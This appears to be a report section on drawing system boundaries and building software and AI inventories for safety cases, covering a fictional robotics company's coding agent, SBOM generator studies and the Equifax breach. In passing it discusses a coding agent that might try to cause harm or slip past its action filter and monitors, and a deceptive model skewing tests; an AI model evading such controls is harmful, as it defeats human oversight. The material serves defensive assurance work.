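A company that buys access to a model has to decide how much of another company's product it will vouch for. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through this problem for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share workspaces with people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots.

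The team playing RobotCorp's staff first tried to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case, but it did not fit. The case depended on Google's own oversight, which customers do not receive with the model. It addressed severe harm, for which the external reviewers had used a $1 billion threshold, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. It also had unresolved defeaters. The team therefore wrote a new case and sorted everything around the agent into what the team would vouch for, what it would rely on and what it would leave to others.

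RobotCorp vouches for the agent as the company has configured it, meaning the model, RobotCorp's agent program and a set of permissions. The system also includes the checks on code the agent writes, the features that keep a robot safe if harmful code gets through, and monitoring for attacks on other company systems.

The safety case relies on several things without justifying them: the basic Gemini 2.5 agent as supplied, the internet and wider network, the company's corporate functions, laws and regulators, and the decision-maker. Gemini is therefore partly inside the system and partly outside it, because RobotCorp will defend its own configuration of the agent but not the model that Google delivers.

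The project leaves deliberate harm by people and harm from the agent's honest mistakes to separate safety cases. It also excludes a full assessment of the company's cybersecurity. But the top-level claim covers both kinds of harm. It is that the probability of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. The project allots half of that probability to human malice and a quarter to mistakes, so three quarters of the permitted risk depends on safety cases that it did not write.

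Some exclusions are only rules that people could break. RobotCorp does not want the agent to touch the safety case or the process for reviewing it, but nothing yet physically prevents this. An employee could use the agent on either one without anyone noticing, and the excluded use would become part of the real system.

RobotCorp's plan for expected changes is more precise than Google DeepMind's. It defines a configuration by its model version, agent program and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code, but it cannot add any to the product until the new configuration passes a fresh round of checks. The claim covers every configuration used during the three months.

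This rule misses changes that leave all three items as they were. Barrett and colleagues note that the agent could become more capable without triggering new checks, as it accumulates information about the code and the people who review it. A new version of a tool that checks the agent's code would also not trigger new checks, unless the company counts that tool as part of the agent program.

The team also found that moving the system boundary could make a safety case possible. At first, it could not construct an adequate argument for allowing general use of Gemini across the company. It then limited use to the product development team and widened the system to include the whole software development process and the robots' surroundings. This gave it places to add controls, such as physical limits on the robots.

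Limiting who may use an agent can reduce the risk if someone enforces the limit, but shortening the description of the system does not. Barrett and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to check whether a safety case succeeds only because its authors narrowed the system boundary.

RobotCorp's case does not show that its boundary would keep anyone safe, because the company is fictional and the team had not gathered evidence that the new controls work. The team also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep funding work on the controls.

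### Relied on but not vouched for

Unknown dependencies tend to be in the things a team relies on but does not vouch for. The team must produce evidence about everything inside the system boundary, so it has to study those parts. If it states its exclusions openly, readers can object to them. But the team can list an outside service by name without examining it. The safety argument then depends on the service working, though nobody on the team has to find out what the service itself depends on.

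A short name can also hide a lot. RobotCorp's description lists "the internet and the broader network" as a single entry, but that entry covers a vast number of machines that other people control. "Corporate functions" could include a login service that several of the company's safeguards share, and the team had no duty to examine that entry. A model's name leaves out the servers that run it and the supplier's plans for changing them.

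RobotCorp intends to look into some of this, but the team had gathered neither of two records that its safety case calls for. The first would show where each software dependency came from, who vouched for it, and what share of all dependencies the record covers. The second would show who wrote each tool that checks the agent's code, because a tool that the agent helped to write might share the agent's blind spots.

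Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to provide more of the missing information. Makers of components for cars and railways already state the conditions under which their safety claims hold and what the buyer must do to meet them. A similar document for an AI model would describe how the model can fail and the exact configuration to which its test results apply. Barrett and colleagues say frontier developers do not yet provide such documents. Until they do, a customer can at least record what it needs from each outside service, who runs the service and how the customer would find out about a change.

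### Assumptions in companies' safety frameworks

AI companies' published safety policies contain little about the assumptions behind their arguments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment for the organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, where zero meant that its policy did not mention the subject. Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency.

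One criterion was whether a company clearly outlined the assumptions behind its "assurance processes", the measures meant to show that a model will not escape human control. Four companies scored zero, and six, including OpenAI and Anthropic, scored 10%. Meta received 25% for acknowledging that a deceptive model could make test results unreliable. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%. It earned this for saying explicitly that such processes need assumptions, for instance about how a model tends to behave, but it did not set out the assumptions behind each process.

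Stelling and colleagues read only the published frameworks, so these scores do not measure how many assumptions the companies have identified internally. They also acknowledge that scoring required judgment. The criterion is narrower than a system boundary, since a company could state its assumptions about a model's behaviour and still not mention the servers that run it. Several companies, including Anthropic and Google, have since revised their frameworks.

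The assessment is not entirely independent of the external review either, because Henry Papadatos of SaferAI worked on both. Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both the review and the RobotCorp study. The three works agree that developers should state their assumptions more clearly, but they come from overlapping groups of people.

### The boundary of the coding agent

For the invented coding agent with 12 components, a boundary around the model would be too narrow, because the team's control case depends on the safeguards. Suppose an outside supplier provides the model, and the company's IT department runs the credential store and the logging service. The team could then draw the boundary like this:

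| Position | Components | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | System prompt, agent program, file editor, command runner, test runner, version-control client, action filter, log reviewer, package mirror | The version and settings of each, with evidence that it works as claimed |
| Relied on but not vouched for | Model, credential store, logging service | Who runs it, what the argument needs from it, and how the team will learn of changes |
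| Excluded | None of the 12; deliberate misuse by employees | Which other safety case covers it |

The team assumes that the model might try to cause harm, but still relies on the model being the version used to test the safeguards. A more capable version might get past them.

Sorting the components also reveals two that are missing from the inventory. The package mirror gets its software from a public archive, and the version-control client connects to a server that holds the company's shared code. The team relies on the archive and the server, so both belong in the middle row.

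## Listing software, models and tools

A team can sort 12 components by hand, but not the libraries inside them. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, can generate an SBOM for almost any project it holds. For *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) collected these SBOMs for 10,000 popular projects, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages. The SBOMs for JavaScript projects listed an average of 1,143 dependencies, about 1,024 of them indirect. Only a program can keep a list that long up to date, so an inventory's quality depends heavily on the program that makes it.

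### How a tool makes an SBOM

If the coding agent's program is written in Python, an SBOM generator can look in four places for the program's web-page library and the text decoder that library needs.

The quickest source to read is the project file, where developers list the libraries they want, often with a range of acceptable versions or no version at all. It would name the web-page library but not the text decoder, which is an indirect dependency. A generator that reads only this file must either leave out the decoder or look it up in a public index and guess which version the program will get.

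A lock file removes the need to guess which versions of its dependencies a system uses. A package manager, the program that downloads and installs libraries, works out compatible versions of all direct and indirect dependencies, and some package managers write the exact result to a lock file. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2026) call these package managers "strong" in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*. They class Poetry as strong, but class Python's standard installer, pip, as weak because it would fetch the text decoder without recording it in a lock file.

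A generator can also examine the finished product, such as a container image, which packages a program with the files it needs to run. It searches for records left by package managers and for files it recognizes. This can reveal programs that no project file lists, such as the agent's version-control client. But a build process may merge several libraries into one file and discard their labels.

Finally, a tool can monitor a running program and record which libraries it loads. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues, 2026) mentions jbom, which does this for Java. This method works well for plug-ins that are selected only after the program starts. However, it will miss a library that the agent needs only for PDF files unless somebody gives the agent a PDF during monitoring.

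Whatever the source, the generator writes an entry for each component it finds. An entry usually has a name, a version and a package URL. The package URL is an identifier that combines the name and version with the place the package came from. The generator also records which components depend on which. Most generators use one of two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security.

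| | Project file | Lock file | Finished product | Running program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect dependency | Absent unless the tool looks it up | Present | Present if its label survives | Present if it loads |
| Code copied into the program | Absent | Absent | Absent unless the scanner compares the code itself | Looks like part of the program |
| Renamed library | Present under the new name | Present under the new name | Usually present under the new name | Usually present under the new name |
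| Plug-in chosen at run time | Absent unless declared | Absent unless declared | Present if the product contains it | Present if it loads |
| Hosted service | Absent | Absent | Absent | At most a network connection |

Developers have good reasons to copy libraries into their products and rename them. In Java, for example, this can prevent a clash with another version of the same library. The practice is common enough that earlier research, cited by Rasheed and colleagues, found 419 vulnerable variants of a single release of one library. They expect AI coding tools to add to the problem because these tools tend to paste in code where a human developer would declare a dependency.

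The four sources combined still leave out hosted services. The agent program may contain a small library that sends requests to the model's supplier. An SBOM would list that library but not the supplier's servers, the software on them or the model.

### Marking a list as complete, incomplete or unknown

An SBOM with 40 entries looks the same whether the program has 40 components or 400, unless its author adds a label. In the "compositions" section of a CycloneDX SBOM, the author can label part of the list as complete, incomplete, unknown or not specified. More specific labels can show, for instance, that the list covers only the company's own components.

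Since version 3, SPDX has attached the completeness label to a relationship. If an SBOM states that the agent program depends on 14 libraries, its author can mark that statement as complete, incomplete or "no assertion". Version 2.3, which many tools still produce, lacks this label. An author can only write that a component has no dependencies, or that the author makes no assertion about them.

These labels fit well into a safety case because they can differ between parts of a system. The coding agent's team might mark the Python libraries complete because they come from a lock file, the command-line tools incomplete because nobody has scanned the agent's machine, and everything behind the model supplier's service unknown. "Unknown" is an assurance deficit because nobody has looked, while "incomplete" is closer to a defeater because the author is stating that something is missing.

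In CycloneDX, "complete" means only that the author knows of no further parts. A generator could apply the label automatically after reading one project file. A reviewer should ask who or what applied the label and on what grounds, and if a part has no label, treat its completeness as unknown.

### What the law requires

The current US baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on July 29, 2026, with 17 partner bodies from the US and abroad. It replaces a 2021 document from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department.

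The 2026 version adds fields for the name and version of the tool that made the SBOM, the context in which it ran, a digital signature, and each component's licence and hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so it can show that two differently named files are identical. CISA also made major changes to the elements on coverage and on how authors identify unknown information. The minimum elements set out what organizations should produce and ask of their suppliers, but they "do not create new requirements".

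The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, though they do not have to publish it. As adopted in 2024, the act applies in full from December 2027. The SBOM has to cover only top-level dependencies, so one for the coding agent could comply by listing the web-page library but not the text decoder. The agent would probably fall outside the act because the company does not sell it.

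An SBOM can easily satisfy its format without describing the system well. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six SBOM generators and found that all of them filled in every field their format makes mandatory. Those fields mostly describe the SBOM itself, including its format version and creator, and Wang and colleagues call the result an "illusion of completeness". None of the 10,000 GitHub SBOMs that Bhuiyan and colleagues examined met the stricter 2021 American rules, because none named the components' suppliers.

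### Six tools, six different lists

Wang and colleagues ran the six generators on 3,287 GitHub projects written in C/C++, Java or Python, each with at least 100 stars. They used the versions current in October 2024, then repeated the process a year later, producing a total of 55,444 SBOMs.

They compared the tools two at a time. For each project, they counted the components that appeared in both SBOMs and divided by the length of the longer one:

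agreement = components in both lists ÷ components in the longer list

After a year of development, average agreement among the tools had fallen from 7.84% in the first round to 6.77% in the second for C and C++, from 12.77% to 8.70% for Java, and from 10.09% to 8.42% for Python.

The tools' lists also changed from one version to the next. On average, the match between a generator's 2024 and 2025 lists was only about half, from 47% for Python to 53% for Java. Updating the generator could therefore add or remove hundreds of entries in the coding agent's inventory even if the agent had not changed. The new fields for a tool's name and version would at least help a reviewer trace the change.

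Two tools can have low agreement without both missing nine components out of ten. If one tool lists ten direct dependencies and another lists the same ten plus 90 indirect ones, their agreement is 10%, although the lists don't contradict each other. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to unclear scope. The formats do not specify whether an SBOM must include indirect dependencies or cover every language in a project.

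### Missing, or only named differently?

Two tools may also find the same component but describe it differently. Wang and colleagues compared entries by giving up to one point each for similarity in name, version and package URL. They counted two entries as the same component if the names matched exactly and the total reached two points. Two entries with the same name but different versions and no package URL would therefore count as different components, and each tool's list would appear to be missing a component that the other had.

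They repeated the comparison with looser and stricter thresholds. When a matching name was enough to count as a match, agreement across the 16 pairings of tools averaged about 13% for C and C++, 14% for Java and 16% for Python. Disagreement about versions and package URLs therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

For some pairs of generators, measured agreement depends mostly on how strictly components must match. Ort and sbom-tool agreed on 76% of components in C and C++ projects when only names had to match. At a slightly stricter threshold, their agreement fell to 3%, largely because ort seldom records package URLs.

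Tools can also write the same component's name differently. For example, one may put "pip:" in front of a Python package's name. Wang and colleagues removed common prefixes like this but may have missed other variations. For Java, they found that GitHub's and Microsoft's generators agreed on about 3% of components, even when only the names had to match. Bhuiyan and colleagues compared package URLs without version numbers and found that the same two generators agreed on 49%, which suggests that naming differences matter a great deal.

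The two studies used different projects, tool versions and formulas, so naming may not explain the whole difference between their results. But anyone who quotes the 7.84% figure should add that another reasonable method can give a result several times higher.

Tools that list the same component can still disagree on its version. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that, in projects written in the language Go, GitHub's and Microsoft's tools agreed on 76.8% of components when versions were ignored and on 32.6% when versions had to match. A wrong version is a smaller problem for a safety case than a missing component, because the team knows what to check, but it is still an error because evidence about one version may not apply to another.

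### Checking the tools against a reference list

To find out what the tools miss, researchers need a list they trust more than any tool's. Wang and colleagues built one by hand for 100 small Python projects. They read the project files, including some with unusual names that a tool might overlook, and searched the code for every library it imported. Two researchers checked each entry, and the finished list had 660 components.

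GitHub's generator found the largest share of the components, 58.5%, but it worked on only 36 of the projects. Cdxgen found 43%, Microsoft's sbom-tool found 24%, and ort and Syft each found less than 20%. The last tool, scancode, found none, and half of its SBOMs listed only the project itself.

Bhuiyan and colleagues used package managers to create the reference lists for 200 projects each in Python, Java and JavaScript. For Python, they installed each project and recorded what pip fetched. For Java, they used Maven to list all dependencies, and for JavaScript they read the lock files. The table shows the average share of each reference list that the generators found.

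| Generator | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Microsoft | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

The Java column shows that the weaker lists truly omitted many components. Microsoft's tool found almost everything that Maven reported, so the information was available, but GitHub's tool found well under half of those components on the same projects.

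A rule in GitHub's generator causes some of these omissions. When a direct dependency has no version number, the generator lists it but leaves out everything it depends on. If the coding agent's project file named the web-page library without a version, the text decoder would be missing from the SBOM. Every indirect dependency in GitHub's SBOMs has a version number only because the generator leaves out the dependencies of any component without one, so that figure does not show that the SBOMs are complete.

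A longer list can be less complete. For Python, GitHub's generator listed more components than Microsoft's but found fewer of the ones that pip had installed. On average, only about a third of GitHub's entries for a Python project matched an installed package. False entries do less damage to a safety case than omissions, but checking them leaves staff less time to look for libraries missing from the list.

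The scores also depend heavily on the reference list. Microsoft's tool scored 24% on Python in one study, which used a hand-made list that included libraries the developers had never declared. It scored 66% in the other, which used a list of what pip installed, so a library the developers forgot to declare would be missing from the reference list too. The projects and probably the tool versions also differed. Neither list includes hosted services, so "98.4% complete" means complete relative to what Maven can list.

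### Comparing SBOMs with the shipped code

SBOMs that researchers generate with tools might be worse than those that developers prepare for their own software. Xiao, Kirat and colleagues tested this in *JBomAudit* (2025), using 25,882 SBOMs that developers had published for Java libraries on Maven Central, a public archive. Their tool worked out from each library's compiled code which other components the library used, and compared the first two layers of these dependencies with the SBOM.

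About 31% of the SBOMs (7,907) omitted at least one direct dependency, with an average of 6.18 missing. Three quarters listed dependencies that the code did not use. Xiao and colleagues matched components by publisher and name, not version, so a wrong version number did not count as an omission.

Around 5% of the missing dependencies had known security flaws. As a result, tools that look up an SBOM's entries in a database of flaws missed 507 vulnerabilities. The incorrect entries caused 105 false alarms.

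These results come from developers who took the trouble to publish an SBOM. Xiao and colleagues checked more than 1,000 projects in other languages, including Python, Rust and JavaScript, and found no SBOMs released by the developers. A safety team therefore has to generate its own SBOMs for most open-source components.

### A component on the list with a link missing

An SBOM can list every component and still omit a dependency between two of them. Rasheed and colleagues describe a file-sharing library in which one part directly calls code from Guava, a popular collection of Java tools, without declaring it. The call works because another part of the library happens to bring in Guava. The SBOM lists Guava but does not show that the first part needs it.

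Rasheed and colleagues built four small Java programs to test the effects of such a gap. Each program used a library that in turn used an old release of Log4j, a logging component with a known security flaw. Three also called the flawed code directly, in different ways, and the fourth never reached it. The SBOMs did not show the direct calls. The researchers then supplied a statement that the intermediate library was not affected by the flaw. Suppliers publish such statements to spare customers false alarms.

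The three scanners should have withdrawn their warnings for only the fourth program, but none did. Grype and CVE-Bin-Tool kept their warnings for all four programs. Trivy withdrew all its warnings, including those for the three programs that could run the flawed code.

The coding agent's team could make the same mistake by dismissing a flaw in a shared library because the file editor never uses the faulty function. If the action filter calls that function directly, and the SBOM does not list that dependency, the flaw remains in a safeguard the team believes it has checked.

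In a second experiment, Rasheed and colleagues gave scanners the SBOM of a program containing a renamed copy of a Log4j component. Both SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, let an author record that one component is a variant of another. Three of the four scanners detected the copy's flaws, but only when an SPDX SBOM included this record. None detected them from a CycloneDX SBOM, even with the record. Documenting a copied library therefore doesn't guarantee that a scanner will use the information.

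These tests used a handful of programs written for the purpose, so they show that the failures can happen but not how often. Rasheed and colleagues also tested a tool that reads compiled code and adds missing links to the SBOM. It found the simplest of the three direct calls and added no false links for the program that never reached the flaw. It could not find the other two, in which the program decides what code to use only at run time.

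### How much of this can better practice fix?

Zhou and colleagues think SBOM generators work well but researchers have been giving them the wrong input. They ran two generators, Trivy and Syft, on lock files instead of project files for 2,414 open-source projects in four languages. If a project lacked a lock file, they used a strong package manager to make one. They report that the resulting SBOMs were accurate and consistent, and hope to "close this debate once and for all".

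Their test cannot settle the whole debate, because they compared each SBOM with the lock file used to generate it. The comparison shows that a generator can copy a lock file faithfully, but it cannot detect components missing from the lock file, such as pasted code, a plug-in or a hosted model.

A lock file does not guarantee a full SBOM either. Every JavaScript project in Bhuiyan and colleagues' reference sample had one, but Trivy and Syft, which Zhou and colleagues also tested, found only 26.5% and 40.0% of the contents. This may be partly because some SBOM generators skip libraries that developers use only for building and testing. That default makes sense for a product that goes to customers, but it would be a poor choice for the coding agent, which runs tests as part of its job.

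Wang and colleagues are less optimistic. They attribute the disagreement between tools to loosely specified formats, and see the lack of progress between 2024 and 2025 as a sign that the problem will not go away without intervention. Bhuiyan and colleagues attribute many of Python's missing versions to developers. Of 9,575 entries without a version, 62% came from project files where developers had not specified one.

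These explanations are compatible because each concerns a different source of error. Developers can fix missing versions with lock files, and the makers of generators can correct their own mistakes. After Xiao and colleagues reported errors to the maintainers of 13 projects, six corrected their SBOMs. Components outside the package manager are harder to list because no file records them. Zhou and colleagues' practical advice still holds for the part of a system that a package manager controls. The coding agent's team should follow it, marking that part complete and the rest incomplete.

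Running a second inventory generator takes little extra work and can expose omissions in the first list. The overlap between the two lists can also help a team estimate how many components both missed, if the team first matches components that the lists name differently.

### What an AIBOM lists

The coding agent's model has no lock file. Unlike a software list, an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) records the model's name, version and licence, its datasets, settings, test results and known limitations, and links to papers and source code.

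Generators make most AIBOMs from documentation. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, asks them to describe each model on a page called a model card. A generator copies information from the model card and accompanying files into a standard format such as CycloneDX. Unlike a lock file, which comes from the software that installed the components, a model card contains whatever its author chose to write. If a developer trained a model on another model's output and did not mention it, the generator cannot detect this.

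In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured how much information AI bills of materials contain. They started with records of 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on each and recorded the completeness score the generator gives its own output.

The score runs from 0 to 100. The generator has a fixed list of fields in five categories. For each category, it calculates the share of fields with something in them and multiplies that by a weight:

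category score = (fields filled in ÷ fields in the category) × weight

It then adds up the five results and takes off a penalty if important fields are empty.

| Category | Weight | Average share filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Basic structure of the document | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% |
| Model's identity and licence | 20 | 81.75% |
| Model card, such as datasets and limitations | 30 | 19.51% |
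| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68.02% |

These averages add up to about 57 points, and penalties lower the mean score to 54.31. All models scored between 46.60 and 68.70. The range is narrow partly because every valid AIBOM gets 20 points for having the right structure.

A field counts as filled in even if its content is useless. Almost every AIBOM had a model description, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that went beyond placeholder text. 39% of AIBOMs included information about datasets, and 17% included information about technical limitations.

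Some fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in all 97,940 AIBOMs. Erfan and colleagues treat these as gaps in documentation. But many model cards have a section on intended use, which suggests that the generator also misses information that is there. The mean of 54.31 therefore reflects both the generator and the model cards.

Even a perfect score would not show that an inventory is complete, because the formula counts fields, not components. If the supplier of the coding agent's model filled in every field, the score would be 100 even if the action filter used a second, smaller model that nobody listed. The score would also be 100 if the supplier named one training dataset and left out nine others, because one name is enough to fill the field. To measure the kind of completeness a safety case needs, researchers would have to compare AIBOMs with a trusted list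 of what went into each model, as they did for Python and Java. For most models, only the developer could supply that list.

The sample is also limited to models that anyone can download. Many companies instead buy access to a model that runs on the supplier's servers, and they depend entirely on what the supplier discloses about it.

### Official guidance on SBOMs for AI

Governments have begun to say what an AI inventory should contain. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, its first guidance on the subject. The document groups the information into seven clusters, which the trade publication SecurityWeek lists as metadata, models, performance indicators, infrastructure, security properties, system-level properties and dataset properties.

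The infrastructure cluster goes well beyond a model card. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, it covers the physical and virtual infrastructure that an AI system needs to work properly, with a link to a hardware list if one exists. A team that filled it in conscientiously would have to list servers and services that no generator can find by reading code.

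The working group intends its elements to supplement an ordinary SBOM, because AI systems are also software. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), notes that the guidance is voluntary but says it may become a reference point in contracts and purchasing. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), expects the text to change as AI develops.

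### Prompts, tools and connectors

An agent also depends on things that are neither software packages nor models, such as its system prompt and its memory, which changes as it works. It may reach its tools through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are separate programs that use a common standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server sends descriptions of its tools to the model, and whoever runs the server can change those descriptions at any time. Such a change could alter the agent's behaviour even if every installed file stayed the same.

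*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" to cover these components. It would add model weights, the datasets used to adjust them, system prompts, initial memory contents and connected tool servers to an SBOM. Each tool server's entry would include its name, version and hash. The survey presents this as a concept, without a working tool, and no standards body has adopted it. Studies that measure how much existing lists of agent tools leave out, like those for Java and Python, are hard to find.

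A one-time list will also miss tools that an agent connects to later. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) proposes using AI agents to keep the inventory current. One records the software environment at the start, another watches the running system for new dependencies and other changes, and a third judges whether known flaws matter in that setting. In tests on several data-analysis tasks, the method captured run-time dependencies better than established record-keeping systems. A team that adopted it would have to add the three agents to its inventory, since they would need access to the system.

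### What the coding agent's lists would contain

The table shows where each of the coding agent's 12 components would normally appear if the team generated an SBOM of the agent's software and obtained an AIBOM from the model's supplier.

| | Component | List | What the list would still leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | AIBOM | The supplier's servers and the software on them |
| 2 | System prompt | Neither | Everything |
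| 3 | Agent program | SBOM | Settings, and plug-ins that it loads later |
| 4 | File editor | SBOM | Which files it may change |
| 5 | Command runner | SBOM | The programs that its commands start |
| 6 | Test runner | SBOM, unless the generator skips testing tools | What it downloads during a test |
| 7 | Version-control client | SBOM, if the team scans the agent's whole machine | The server it connects to |
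| 8 | Action filter | SBOM | Its rules, and any model it uses |
| 9 | Log reviewer | SBOM | Its instructions, and any model it uses |
| 10 | Package mirror | Neither | Everything |
| 11 | Credential store | Neither | Everything |
| 12 | Logging service | Neither | Everything |

The SBOM would cover seven components and the AIBOM one, leaving four that neither would list. The package mirror, credential store and logging service would be missing because they run on other machines. The company could generate a separate SBOM for each, but only if it already knew that the agent depends on them.

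The team's safety argument relies heavily on these four, so somebody would have to enter them by hand. CycloneDX has a section for recording who provides a service and what data passes through it. The team could enter the system prompt as a file with a hash, so that a reviewer can tell whether anyone has edited it since the tests.

Some omissions in the right-hand column matter as much as a missing component. The SBOM would show that the company has installed the action filter, but not whether its rules are the ones the team tested or whether the agent program sends it every action. The engineer's restart script and the copy of the agent on a rented server would appear on neither list, because the team would not have known to run a generator on them.

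## Searching for components that nobody listed

The restart script and the rented server are not on any list, but both leave traces. Somebody pays for the server every month. The copy of the agent running on it needs a key to use the model, so the model's supplier has a record of each request. The script starts programs at night, when no engineer is at work. A safety team can collect records of such payments, requests and program starts and compare them with its inventory.

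Records kept for purposes other than safety, such as cloud bills, are a valuable check on the inventory because they don't depend on what the safety team believes about the system. An accountant who pays the bill will pay for a server even if the safety team forgot to list it.

### What each kind of record can show

Four kinds of records are widely available. In the table, a host is any computer that the company's software runs on.

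| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network records | Which machines communicate, when and how much | Activity within one machine; traffic that bypasses the recording point; usually the contents of encrypted traffic |
| Cloud bills | Rented machines, storage and model use that the company pays for | Free services; accounts that employees pay for themselves; machines the company owns |
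| Identity and credential logs | Which account or key used which service, and often from where | Services that need no login; which of several programs used a shared key |
| Software seen on hosts | Installed programs, running programs and scheduled jobs | Hosts without a scanner; programs that run briefly between scans; a supplier's servers |

The coding agent's hidden parts would show up in different places. The rented server is outside the company's network, so if its copy of the agent contacts the model supplier directly, those requests will not appear in the company's network records. The server will appear on the company's cloud bill if the company pays for it. If an engineer rented it with a personal card, the best remaining clue may be the model supplier's log, which could show the company's key in use from an unfamiliar address.

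By contrast, the restart script would appear in a list of scheduled jobs on its host. It would be hard to spot from traffic or spending, because the agent it launches contacts the same services as during the day and the script costs nothing.

Internal network records would show the small settings server, because both safeguards connect to it to load their rules. They would also show the nightly transfer of shared code to the outside backup service. But a team that collected records only from the agent's machine would miss this transfer, because it starts on a different machine.

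Some changes, such as a rewritten tool description on an MCP server, leave almost no trace in any of the four.

### Matching the records to the inventory

The team first has to choose what period of records to search. A week of records will usually miss a job that runs on the first of each month, while a year of records will include many machines that no longer exist. The team then has to work out which entries refer to the same thing. A server may appear as an IP address in the network records, a product code on the bill and an account name in the login log.

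Once the names match, the team can look for components that appear in the records but not in the inventory. Each component needs an owner who can explain what it does. Some will turn out to be unrelated to the agent, and the team can record why it excluded them.

Components that are on the inventory but absent from the records also deserve attention. Suppose the network records don't show the log reviewer fetching any logs last month. The records may have a gap, or the safeguard may have stopped running. If it has stopped, the safety case is wrong even with a complete inventory.

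The team can check its records for gaps by running a harmless program on a host, having it contact an outside address, and seeing which records show the program or its connection. If the network records omit the test connection, they are poor evidence that the host has no other outside connections.

### Equifax: an unlisted component and a blind monitor

The 2017 breach at Equifax, an American company that compiles credit reports, involved both an incomplete inventory and a broken source of records. The attackers got in through a website where people could upload documents to dispute errors in their credit reports. The website used Apache Struts, a free web application framework. In March 2017, Struts turned out to have a flaw that let outsiders run commands on the server.

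Equifax learned of the flaw promptly. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes how the company forwarded a government warning to its system administrators. But the mailing list, itself an inventory of people and what they looked after, was out of date, and the people responsible for fixing the portal did not receive the message.

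IT World Canada's *Congress report*, a press account of an investigation by Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee, says the email did go to more than 400 people on March 9 and told them to fix any system running Struts within 48 hours. Recipients could follow that instruction only if they knew which systems ran Struts. The security and IT departments kept separate, incomplete lists of software, and when Equifax came to suspect an attack, it was surprised to learn that the portal used Struts. Company policy required every application to have designated owners, but the portal had none.

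Without a reliable list, Equifax had to search for vulnerable copies of Struts. A scan on March 9 found none, but House investigators heard that it had checked the server's main directory and not the subdirectory that would have revealed Struts. On March 15, Equifax scanned 958 internet-facing systems twice with a different tool and again found nothing. Each scan made the situation look better than it was by adding apparent evidence that Equifax had no vulnerable copies left.

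The company also had a device that decrypted traffic to and from the portal so that other tools could inspect it for attacks. The device needed a valid digital certificate to do this, an electronic credential that has to be renewed periodically, but the certificate had expired. By default, the device then let traffic through without decrypting it, so the inspection tools could not read it. The safeguard failed open, as the coding agent's action filter did in the earlier calculation.

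From May 13, attackers used the portal to search Equifax's databases. They found stored usernames and passwords, which let them move from the three databases the portal needed to 48 unrelated ones. They ran about 9,000 queries and took the results out in small encrypted batches over roughly 76 days. An inventory that listed only the portal and the three databases it used would have omitted the others that an attacker who controlled the portal could reach.

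Equifax discovered the breach when it repaired the monitor. On July 29, staff installed 67 new certificates and "almost immediately" noticed a suspicious request from an address in China, according to IT World Canada. Equifax took the portal offline the next day. The attackers had left the logs on the affected systems intact, so investigators could use this second kind of record to reconstruct the queries and identify whose data had been stolen.

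Equifax had some warning about the expired certificates. An entry in one of its internal trackers, dated January 20, 2017, noted that the devices were missing certificates and that this limited the company's view of web attacks. In the language of safety cases, somebody had recorded a defeater for the claim that Equifax monitored the portal, but the claim stayed in use. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) reports that over 300 certificates had expired, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

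The official accounts differ on some figures:

| | GAO | House Oversight Committee |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | At least 145.5 million in the US, and nearly 1 million elsewhere | 148 million |
| How long the certificate had been expired | About 10 months when the breach occurred | 19 months without a view of the stolen data leaving |

The first difference arises partly because the count grew from an initial 143 million. The second is harder to explain. The 10-month figure implies that the certificate expired around the middle of 2016, but IT World Canada reports that the House report gives the date as January 31, 2016. That is about 15 months before the data theft began and 18 months before Equifax installed the new certificates. GAO relied on information from Equifax and did not independently assess its security controls. The discrepancy matters little for judging the monitoring,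 because on either account the device could not inspect encrypted traffic at any point during the theft.

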